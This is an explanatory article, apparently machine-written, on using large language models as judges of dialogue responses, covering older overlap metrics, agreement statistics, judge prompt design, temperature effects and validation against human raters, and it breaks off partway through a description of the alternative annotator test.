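# LLM judges for dialogue responses, and what a random-selection control shows about them

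## What is being scored, and why a language model is asked to score it

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts, usually texts that another model wrote. Developers of chatbots and game characters use such judges to assess their system's dialogue. The judge receives a prompt containing the conversation, the response to be scored and some instructions, and returns a number or a preference. The response is a single turn, and it has to fit its context, which includes the earlier turns and any persona, facts or game state that the speaker should respect.

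Suppose a game has an innkeeper called Mara. Last night she watched a flood destroy the bridge on the north road. A player asks her whether to take the north road to the town of Harrow. The table lists four responses that a system might produce, with the names used for them in later sections.

| Name | Mara's response | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Apt | "No, the flood took the bridge last night. Go round by the mill." | Correct and useful |
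| Dull | "I wouldn't, if I were you." | Acceptable, but says little |
| Contradictory | "Yes, go over the bridge and you will reach Harrow by night." | Fluent, but the bridge is gone |
| Mismatched | "That comes to six coppers for the bread and the honey." | A real response from another conversation |

Almost anyone would rank the apt response first and the mismatched one last. The dull and contradictory responses are harder to rank. The contradictory response is specific and lively, so a scorer who focuses on style and forgets the flood could easily prefer it.

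### Many right answers

"Only if you can swim" would also be a good answer from Mara, and it shares no word with the apt response. A remark in conversation normally has several good answers. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency line. The dispatcher may ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or whether the intruder is still in the house. For the study, crowdworkers wrote four further responses for each of 6,740 contexts from a set of everyday dialogues. Other workers then rated a sample from 100 contexts and found 92% of the new responses appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

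Older automatic measures are poorly suited to this. They count the words a response shares with a reference, which is a response that a person gave in the same context. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses the share of the response's single words, word pairs and longer runs that also occur in the reference. The two-word version, BLEU-2, is b × √(P₁ × P₂), where P₁ is the share of matching words, P₂ is the share of matching pairs, and b is a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, a common version of the text summarization measure ROUGE, uses the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

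With Mara's apt response as the reference, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L both score the contradictory response, which sends the player into the river, above the other responses. Five of its 12 words match the reference ("go", "the", "bridge", "by", "night"), as does one of its 11 word pairs ("the bridge"), so its BLEU-2 is about 0.18. Its ROUGE-L is 0.24. The mismatched response gets 0 on BLEU-2 and, because it contains "the" twice, 0.17 on ROUGE-L. The dull response and "Only if you can swim" get 0 on both measures.

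### Correlation, and what Liu and colleagues found

One example shows little about how good a measure is, so researchers compare its scores with people's ratings over many responses. They usually summarize the comparison as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose people rate the apt response 5 and an automatic scorer gives it 9 out of 10. The dull response gets 3 from people and 6 from the scorer, the contradictory one gets 2 and 8, and the mismatched one gets 1 and 1.

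- Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Here it is 0.77.
- Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores, so only the order counts. Here it is 0.80.
- Kendall's tau goes through every pair of responses and subtracts the share that the two scorers order differently from the share that they order alike. Five of the six pairs agree, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

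The scorer puts only one pair in the wrong order, the dull and the contradictory response, but that is probably the pair a developer most needs it to get right. The correlations stay high largely because the mismatched response ranks last in both lists. Without it, Pearson's and Spearman's both drop to 0.50 and Kendall's to 0.33.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for the measures then in use. They took 20 contexts from each of two collections of conversations, one of casual exchanges on Twitter and one of technical help for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five responses: one from a human writer, three from different dialogue systems, and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each response was, from 1 to 5. The team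 dropped two who agreed too little with the rest.

On Twitter, BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. ROUGE's correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 responses. On the Ubuntu data, no measure correlated significantly with the human ratings. The volunteers were far more consistent with each other. When the team split them at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95. That is a generous ceiling for the automatic measures, because pooling a dozen raters hides their individual disagreements and the five responses per context covered almost the whole range of quality.

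BLEU's modest correlation with human ratings on Twitter depended partly on punctuation and very common words. It fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the team removed them. Scores from the single-word version of BLEU also averaged 0.17 for responses close to the reference in length and 0.10 for the others, although people rated the two groups about equally.

More references help somewhat. Gupta and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings of 0.03 with one reference per context and 0.21 with five. But 0.21 is still weak, and few developers have five references for every context. Even so, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025, found that BLEU was still the most frequent automatic measure in the dialogue papers.

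### Human raters and their disagreements

The alternative is to ask people, which takes time and requires difficult choices about how to collect their ratings. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having crowdworkers rate chatbots, each taking roughly four to six hours of labour per model or pair of models. No method was best overall, and the results depended heavily on which one was used. Workers who chatted with two models at once, choosing between their responses at each turn, found one model more human than the other in 93% of conversations. Workers who read finished conversations with the same two models preferred that model only 54% of the time. Ratings of single models also shifted with the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available.

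People also disagree with each other, and the raw percentage of agreement is a poor measure of this because raters can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two raters sort 100 responses into acceptable and unacceptable, and agree on 82. If each accepts 50 responses, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.64. If each accepts 90, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters and to graded scales.

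Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change the result. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), most raters found 82.1% of 421 user turns natural, yet kappa was 0.057. Kappa was low partly because nearly all the turns got the same label, which makes chance agreement high. But the raters also differed, with one finding 11.9% of the turns they saw natural and another finding 100%. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) works through two cases with 94.4% agreement, where alpha is 0.24 in one and −0.06 in the other.

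Chance-corrected agreement between people rating dialogue tends to be moderate. Experts who scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management reached kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration, according to *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026). Agreement also varies by criterion. In *SocialPersona* (2026), three people rated 30 responses, and alpha was 0.79 for fluency but 0.65 for how well a response covered the user's interests. Discarding ratings can also produce a high value. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) raised alpha for appropriateness from 0.431 to 0.815 by removing about a quarter of the ratings as outliers.

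Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of experts rated conversational responses and was unanimous on only about half. The experts differed over length, tone, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns mental-health chatbots, one expert scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The two seem to have applied different standards, so the average of their scores may not match either expert's opinion.

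### From human raters to LLM judges

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (May 2023), Chiang and Lee proposed giving a language model the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters. Three English teachers and several models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early, much weaker language model. Two of the models showed no clear preference for the human stories. A stronger one, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, rated the human stories higher on all four criteria, as the teachers did.

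The match between that model and the teachers was weaker on individual stories. Kendall's tau between their ratings was between 0.12 and 0.22 for grammar, cohesion and likability, and reached about 0.4 only for relevance to the story's prompt. The teachers barely agreed with each other (alpha was never above 0.33), so no scorer could have matched their ratings closely. Still, a model that separates two groups of texts on average may be poor at ranking the texts within each group.

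Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name and studied it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so a kappa-style correction for chance reduces these figures to 0.70 and 0.62. With ties included, agreement was 66% and 63% against a chance level of 33%, or about 0.49 and 0.45 after correction. GPT-4 matched the experts about as well as they matched each other, but "over 80% agreement" makes the match look closer than it is because it includes agreement expected by chance.

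The other reason to use a language model is cost. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three people need about 35 hours to score a weekly batch of 100 five-minute voice conversations, while the model calls for the same job cost a few dollars. For a different task, checking written rationales, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates $0.60 per item for three human raters and $0.017 for a GPT-6 Astra judge. Both estimates are rough, but the gap is too large for more exact figures to change the conclusion.

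In the papers that Yang and colleagues surveyed, the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% by 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. But papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human ratings, after adjusting for year, task and venue, so LLM judges did not simply replace human evaluation. Only 37% of the papers with an LLM judge checked it against human judgments.

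When researchers do run that check, the human evaluation is often limited. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers with human evaluation and found a median of three raters and 170 samples. Only about half of the papers with several raters reported how well the raters agreed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that the model score everything and people score a subsample, with the study's designer working out the required size of the subsample in advance.

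### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, a difference that a high agreement figure can blur. Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same judge, or another one, scores the same responses again. Validity is how well the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. A judge that only counts words would give Mara's apt response 13, the contradictory one 12, the mismatched one 11 and the dull one 6 every time. Its scores would be perfectly reliable but close to worthless as a measure of whether Mara answered the player.

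LLM judges can show a milder form of the same fault. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts in two ways. Some edits left the quality being judged unchanged, so the verdict should stay the same. Others changed that quality with a minimal edit, so the verdict should change too. Judges that scored 0.945 out of 1 for steadiness under the first kind of edit scored only 0.319 for responding to the second.

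Many developers check their judge by having it score randomly selected responses as well, and they take low scores as proof that it can tell good responses from poor ones. Differences between groups have misled researchers before. Liu and colleagues also tried measures that compare the meanings of words. On the Ubuntu data, these clearly separated stronger dialogue systems from weaker ones but had no significant correlation with people's ratings. Even the word counter scores Mara's mismatched response lower than her apt one. What, then, do low scores for randomly selected responses show about a judge?

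## How an LLM judge turns a response into a score

A judge's score depends on the developer's choice of what input the judge gets, which qualities it assesses, what answers it may give and how a program combines those answers. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of these choices. It describes ChatNPC, a game companion that talks to the player and adapts its responses to the player's emotions. While preparing their data, the researchers had an LLM judge score responses from 1 to 10.

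### The ChatNPC judge, step by step

The judge receives four inputs: the player's words, a description of the current game state, a role-play scenario that describes the companion, and the response. The inputs do not identify the system that wrote the response. The judge can penalize a contradiction only if its inputs include the fact being contradicted. If the description of Mara's game left out the flood, her contradictory response would look helpful. The game-state descriptions in the ChatNPC test set have a median length of seven words, so they must leave out a great deal.

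Before scoring, the judge identifies the player's emotion and the parts of the game state that matter. It then checks whether the response addresses what the player said, fits and uses the game state, suits the player's emotion, and stays within the role-play scenario. After these checks, it chooses a score from a rubric. The table gives a shortened version of the rubric and shows where Mara's responses would belong.

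| Score | Description, shortened | Mara's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ignores the player or contradicts the game state | Mismatched, contradictory |
| 3–4 | Loosely related, but misses the main point or misreads the game state | |
| 5–6 | Addresses the player and broadly fits, but generic or partly off target | Dull |
| 7–8 | Addresses the player clearly and uses the game state correctly, with minor issues | Apt, on a strict reading |
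| 9–10 | Uses the game state precisely, suits the emotion and stays fully in character | Apt, on a generous reading |

The mismatched and contradictory responses share a band for different reasons, and a judge that spots the first fault may still miss the second.

LLM judges tend to favour long, enthusiastic responses and to bunch their scores near the top of the scale. Adjeisah and colleagues therefore instruct the judge not to reward length, enthusiasm or creativity for their own sake. They also tell it that the response may be good, average or poor, and that a typical acceptable one should get about 5 or 6. They publish no figures showing whether these instructions worked.

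The judge returns an analysis of the player's emotion, an assessment and a score, in that order, in a format that a program can read. The order matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, so the score can only draw on the text before it. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ask their judge to analyse first, but their output format puts the score before the evidence and reasoning. Unless the model reasons before starting the formatted output, the reasoning in that output can only justify a score the model has already given.

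A program then extracts the number. This is harder when the judge writes freely, because its reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". The extraction program in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) looks for the label "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. Failures can be rare when the output format is fixed. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used a fixed format and got a readable verdict from 16,996 of 17,000 calls.

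Some developers call the judge several times for each response. Zhang and colleagues, for example, average the scores from three calls. Developers then usually average across the test set to get one figure per system. This average can hide variation, since a mean of 6 may come from a system that always scores 6 or from one that alternates between 3 and 9. The number of responses can also overstate the amount of evidence. ChatNPC's test set has 512 rows but only 221 distinct game states, and 379 of the rows share their game state with at least one other.

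Adjeisah and colleagues used their judge to flag poor outputs for human review, and say its ratings were not final evaluation metrics. Their main comparison of systems uses ROUGE-L and a version of ROUGE based on word meanings, with human-edited responses as references. People reviewed a random sample of the data, so it is unclear what part the flags played in the review. The team writes that the judge rated four qualities, but the published prompt has it give only one score, for relevance to the context. They also say they report each system's mean judge score, but no table contains these means.

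### The judge model and its temperature

The ChatNPC judge was Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The same model is a baseline in the main results table, although Adjeisah and colleagues call the judge distinct from all the systems they evaluated. A distinct judge would guard against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Another baseline, Mythalion 13B, is built on Llama 2 13B, and ChatNPC itself uses the larger Llama 2 70B. According to the main text, Llama 2 70B wrote the candidate responses for human review, but an appendix lists Llama 2 13B instead. If the appendix is right and the judge screened those candidates, it was scoring its own writing.

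The account of temperature is also puzzling. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next token (a word or part of a word) is. Adjeisah and colleagues set it to 0.5 and 0.7 "to ensure score determinism", but these settings still allow a lot of randomness. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge would give a 5 with probability 0.1, a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.3.

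- At 0.7 the probabilities become 0.05, 0.69 and 0.26.
- At 0.5 they become 0.02, 0.78 and 0.20, so two identical calls would still return different scores about 35% of the time.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, the team uses these two temperatures to make a model produce two different responses. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) likewise uses 0.5 to introduce variability and 0 for repeatability. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the effect of temperature by having a judge score each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

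An LLM judge can give the same response different scores even at temperature 0, partly because hosted models process requests in batches and round their arithmetic slightly differently each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a Claude judge was almost perfectly repeatable at temperature 0, while GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for the same essay had an average standard deviation of 0.39.

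### Four ways to ask for a judgment

ChatNPC's judge uses pointwise scoring, which means it scores one response at a time on a fixed scale. The main alternatives are pairwise comparison, scoring against a reference, and closed questions. A developer can combine these methods, for example by adding a reference to any of the others.

| Format | What the judge returns | What it can report | What it cannot report |
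|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | A score for one response | A level of quality, and an average for each system | Small differences, if many responses get the same score |
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two responses, or a tie | Which response is better, and how often a system wins | Whether both responses are good or both are poor |
| Reference-guided scoring | A score or verdict, given a model answer | How close a response comes to a known good one | The merit of a good response unlike the reference, unless the judge looks past it |
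| Closed question | Yes or no, or a label from a list | How often a specific fault or outcome occurs | Anything that the question leaves out |

Ties are a serious limitation of pointwise scoring. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of response pairs received identical scores. When the same model compared two responses directly, it nearly always chose one, even though the prompt allowed ties.

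Comparison takes more judge calls, however. Scoring one response from each of ten systems takes ten calls. Comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because the order can affect the verdict. A compromise is to show the judge two responses together and ask for a score for each. In *MENLO* (2025), this raised the accuracy of the resulting preferences by up to 18.0% over scoring each response alone. Adding three graded examples to the prompt helped less than adding a second response.

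A reference works best when there is one right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave judges 600 difficult exam questions, each with a model's answer and the verified correct one. The judges' verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because where at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. Dialogue is less suited to references. A judge given the apt response as its reference could mark down "Only if you can swim" because it doesn't mention the mill.

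A judge can be asked closed questions, which are more specific than a request for an overall impression. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of voice models talk to each other and asked a Claude Opus 5 judge whether each model had kept to its assigned role. The judge could answer yes, partly or no. In another task, the judge only named the option the pair had settled on, and a program checked whether that option was correct. Closed questions make the judge's work easy to check, but the scores depend heavily on how the labels are converted. Kim and colleagues counted "partly" as a success, so a model that drifted out of its role scored the same as one that never did. They also acknowledge that their measures do not assess how naturally a model converses.

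For Mara, a developer could ask, "Does the response imply that the north road is passable?" The contradictory response would fail and the other three would pass, including the one about the bread and honey. A second question would have to check whether she answered the player at all.

### PairEval: a comparison that yields a score

*PAIREVAL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise comparison to give each response its own score. The judge compares two conversations, one ending in the response to be scored and the other in a human-written response, and estimates the probability that the first response is better. The method averages this probability over both orders of presentation and over three comparison conversations drawn at random from a collection of everyday dialogues. Each comparison response appears with its own context, so it is not mismatched. A high score means the response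 suits its conversation better than those human responses suit theirs.

Park and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, as the judge. In each training pair, one response was the real continuation of a conversation. The other was either a random line from elsewhere or a hard negative, which a person wrote to sound relevant but be unsuitable as a response. For comparison, the team trained the same model on the same material to predict whether a single response was good, and used the probability of "yes" as a pointwise score.

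Across six sets of human ratings, the pairwise and pointwise versions ranked responses about equally well, with average Spearman correlations of 0.63 and 0.62. The pairwise scores were closer to a straight-line match with the human ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.50 for the pointwise scores. The pairwise version had a clearer advantage in telling original responses from deliberately damaged ones, a test in which it received both together. It chose the original 96.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the pointwise version. The gap was largest for repetitive text (98.4% and 71.9%).

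The hard negatives also mattered. When Park and colleagues replaced them with more random lines, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.40 on one set of everyday dialogues, but by less than 0.07 on three others. The model evidently learned less about the differences people notice from random lines alone.

### Probability-weighted scores

A pointwise judge can also produce finer scores without a second response. When it is about to write its score, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "3" and "4". G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses these probabilities in place of the single score that the model writes. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes a list of evaluation steps for the quality in question. The scoring prompt includes these steps, and the final score is

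S = Σ v × P(v),

where v runs over the allowed scores and P(v) is the probability of each. If some probability falls on tokens that are not scores, the method ignores them and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 assigns these probabilities to two of Mara's responses.

| Response | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
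| Dull | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.30 |
| Contradictory | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 3 | 2.70 |

For the dull response, S = 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.30. The two responses have the same most likely score but different weighted scores. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), weighting also improved the separation between climate disclosures from "A-List" companies and those from other companies.

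Weighting scores by their probabilities adds little when the model is nearly certain of one score, as models often are. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) found probabilities close to 100% for the chosen answer and recalculated them at a temperature of 10 to spread them out. A related problem arises when the judge writes its reasoning before the score. If it writes that a response is mediocre, the score probabilities depend on that sentence, and another call might produce a different one. *G-VEval* (2024) therefore defines the score as an average over possible reasoning texts as well as over scores.

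The developer also needs access to the probabilities. Without it, they can call the judge many times and average the scores, as *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) does with about 100 samples. Some newer models return a probability for each option directly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 pairwise questions twice to five such models, and four of them made the same choice both times on every question. None of these methods ensures that the judgment is correct, and a judge that overlooks the flood will still give the contradictory response a high score.

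### Which design choices make a difference

Clear criteria matter a lot for open-ended tasks. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of the judge's prompt and measured how well its scores correlated with human scores. The tasks ranged from following instructions to using tools, and each had detailed criteria written by hand.

| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
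|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria need not describe every score. Describing only the lowest and highest worked at least as well as describing all five.

More detail in the prompt does not always help, though. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten newer models rate single sentences, using three levels of prompt detail and four scales. For sentiment, where people largely agree, detail made almost no difference. For toxicity, where they agree less, the judges' agreement with human ratings (alpha) rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompts to 0.941 with the longest. In the exam task, longer prompts changed overall accuracy little, but the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Rating dialogue is probably more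 like rating toxicity than sentiment, since raters often disagree about it.

The choice of scale can also shift scores. In the same study, changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. Most of this shift came from a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because judges took zero to mean "neutral". Finer scales had smaller errors than seven-point ones (0.44 points compared with 0.55). But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores matched people's most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither establishes which scale suits dialogue.

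Written reasoning helps mainly when the prompt is vague. When given criteria and a reference, Yamauchi and colleagues' GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without it. When given neither, it had a correlation of 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that reducing their models' reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency. Yorke found a larger effect in a GPT-4.1 judge that compared answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, where asking for the verdict alone raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdict-only prompt also left out several other instructions, including one to check for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

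Averaging scores from repeated calls improves a judge more dependably. When Yamauchi and colleagues made their GPT-4o judge always write its most likely output, its scores had a correlation of 0.635 with human ratings. Taking the mean of five sampled scores raised the correlation to 0.666, while the median and the most common score each reached about 0.65. When the sampled scores are split between 4 and 5, the mean can fall between them, but the median and the most common score usually cannot. Averaging the scores of three different models also reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37% in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks.

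Averages over a test set are much steadier than the individual judgments behind them. When Yorke repeated an unchanged setup at temperature 0, the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, and the overall score moved by about one point out of 100. A developer comparing two systems can tolerate this, but one who uses a judge to flag individual responses, as in ChatNPC, could get a noticeably different set of flags on a second run.

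## Agreement with people, with other judges and with itself

A developer can compare a judge's scores with human ratings, with another judge's scores, or with the same judge's earlier scores, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a judge misses the flood and gives Mara's contradictory response an 8. It may give the same 8 on every later run, and a second judge that also misses the flood will agree with it. In this case, only the comparison with human ratings can reveal the error, and only if the raters remember the flood and score the response accordingly.

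### Weak and strong agreement with human raters

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found fairly weak agreement between LLM judges and people. They wanted to use a judge's scores to train a model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. To choose the judge, they compared three models' scores with human ratings of 50 samples. Even after extensive work on the prompt, the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality (the purpose behind a remark) and 0.35 for style. The correlations were above 0.5 for two other criteria, which measure how much of the real reply's meaning and information the response preserves.

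Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of a correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.56 for a correlation of 0.34 and 0.26 to 0.68 for one of 0.5, so some of the difference between the criteria could be due to chance.

King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, found closer agreement. They tested coding assistants that must talk to a simulated user to find out what the user wants. The judge, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, scored whole dialogues from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence. People rated 360 dialogues, 30 from each of 12 systems, on the same scale. King and Flanigan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, weighted by the square of each disagreement, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. Kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

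The judge ranked whole systems better than these figures might suggest, probably because averaging cancels out some of its errors. Human naturalness ratings differed significantly for 42 of the 66 pairs of systems, and the judge put all 42 in the same order as people. For coherence, it matched the human order in 43 of 51 such pairs. But this test leaves out pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly, which are probably the hardest to rank.

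*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a negotiation exercise with 23 turns. Each turn had a scripted response by a human author and one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Thirty-eight participants each rated both responses for about half of the turns on six criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the same responses, first without examples and then with a few rated examples in its prompt. The table gives Pearson's correlation between Gemini's and the participants' ratings of overall quality.

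| Responses | No examples | Six random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | −0.001 | 0.659 |
| Written by people | 0.632 | 0.516 |
| Both together | 0.519 | 0.659 |

The rise in agreement from zero to 0.659 applies only to the model's responses. Agreement on human-written responses fell. On one of the narrower criteria, the use of background knowledge, it fell much further, from 0.840 to 0.079.

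The result of 0.659 also calls for caution because it is based on only 23 responses by the model and is the best from four ways of choosing examples. The other three gave 0.144, 0.281 and 0.358. The judge was also given examples of how these participants had rated other turns of the same conversation, whereas most developers want scores for new conversations.

The judge gave every response the top score for being understandable, with or without examples. Because its scores never varied, no correlation could be calculated. The participants also gave high scores for this criterion, so the judge may well have been right, but its scores could not help anyone choose between responses.

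### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of judge model probably explains little of the difference between the first two studies, because the weaker figures came from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of its time, and the better ones came from a fairly small open-weight model.

The criteria probably matter more. A judge can check whether a response preserves the information in a real reply by comparing the two, but to score intentionality it has to infer what the speaker was trying to do, and raters may infer different things.

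Agreement also depends on how widely quality varies. Some of King and Flanigan's systems failed in obvious ways. Those built on the model Devstral never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of dialogues, and those built on GPT-5 often repeated parts of their own instructions. People and judges can easily agree about such failures, which raises overall agreement, just as adding random responses to a test set inflates a correlation.

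In a larger comparison, *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. Agreement again varied widely, depending on the quality being rated, the raters' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The models matched human ratings better on human-written text, as Gemini did in the role-play study before it was given examples. This is a drawback for developers, who mostly want to score model-written text.

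A judge's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another. Someone who plans to score Mara's responses for consistency with the game needs human ratings of that consistency on similar responses.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Like Zheng and colleagues, many researchers compare the agreement between judge and human with the agreement between two humans. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for a judge that decides whether a chatbot's response breaks a given rule. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) and *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) did it for judges that label what a model does when a user challenges it.

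| Study | Decision | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the response break the rule? | 0.71 (90 items) | 0.76 (the same 90) |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Which of four things happened to the model's claim? | 0.52 (320 items) | 0.54 (100 of them) |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | Did the model hold its position or give in? | 0.41 to 0.47 (30 items) | 0.40 (the same 30) |

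In each study, the judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was about as high as people's agreement with each other. But the errors can differ even when the kappas are similar. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge matched the humans' label in only 44.9% of the cases where both humans agreed. This rose to 85.2% when the four labels were reduced to two, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim. The judge evidently missed fine distinctions that both humans had drawn in the same way.

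A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other also has not shown much when two people have a kappa of 0.40 on 30 items. *Beyond Social Pressure* attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases near the boundary between labels. This is plausible, since the judge and the main human annotator mostly differed by one step on the full three-step scale.

### When there is no single correct rating

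Researchers usually validate a judge by combining several human ratings of each response into one "gold label", often by majority vote, and counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that no such label exists for many responses.

One account gives three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or find more than one answer reasonable when the form allows only one. Majority voting treats all of this variation as noise, but the experts in *GrowLoop* who disagreed about whether a response should offer advice were not being careless.

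Suppose ten raters must say whether Mara's dull response, "I wouldn't, if I were you," is good. All ten think that either answer is reasonable, but seven choose "no" and three choose "yes", so the gold label is "no". A judge that answers "yes" gets the item wrong, although all ten raters would have accepted its answer.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Another option is to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable. The choice of method can change which judge a developer selects. When the team compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model ranked first by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers.

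### The alternative annotator test

Even with good human ratings, a developer has to decide how much agreement with them is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a judge may replace a human rater. The rule requires at least three people to have rated the same responses.

1. Leave out one person and use the other people's ratings as the standard.
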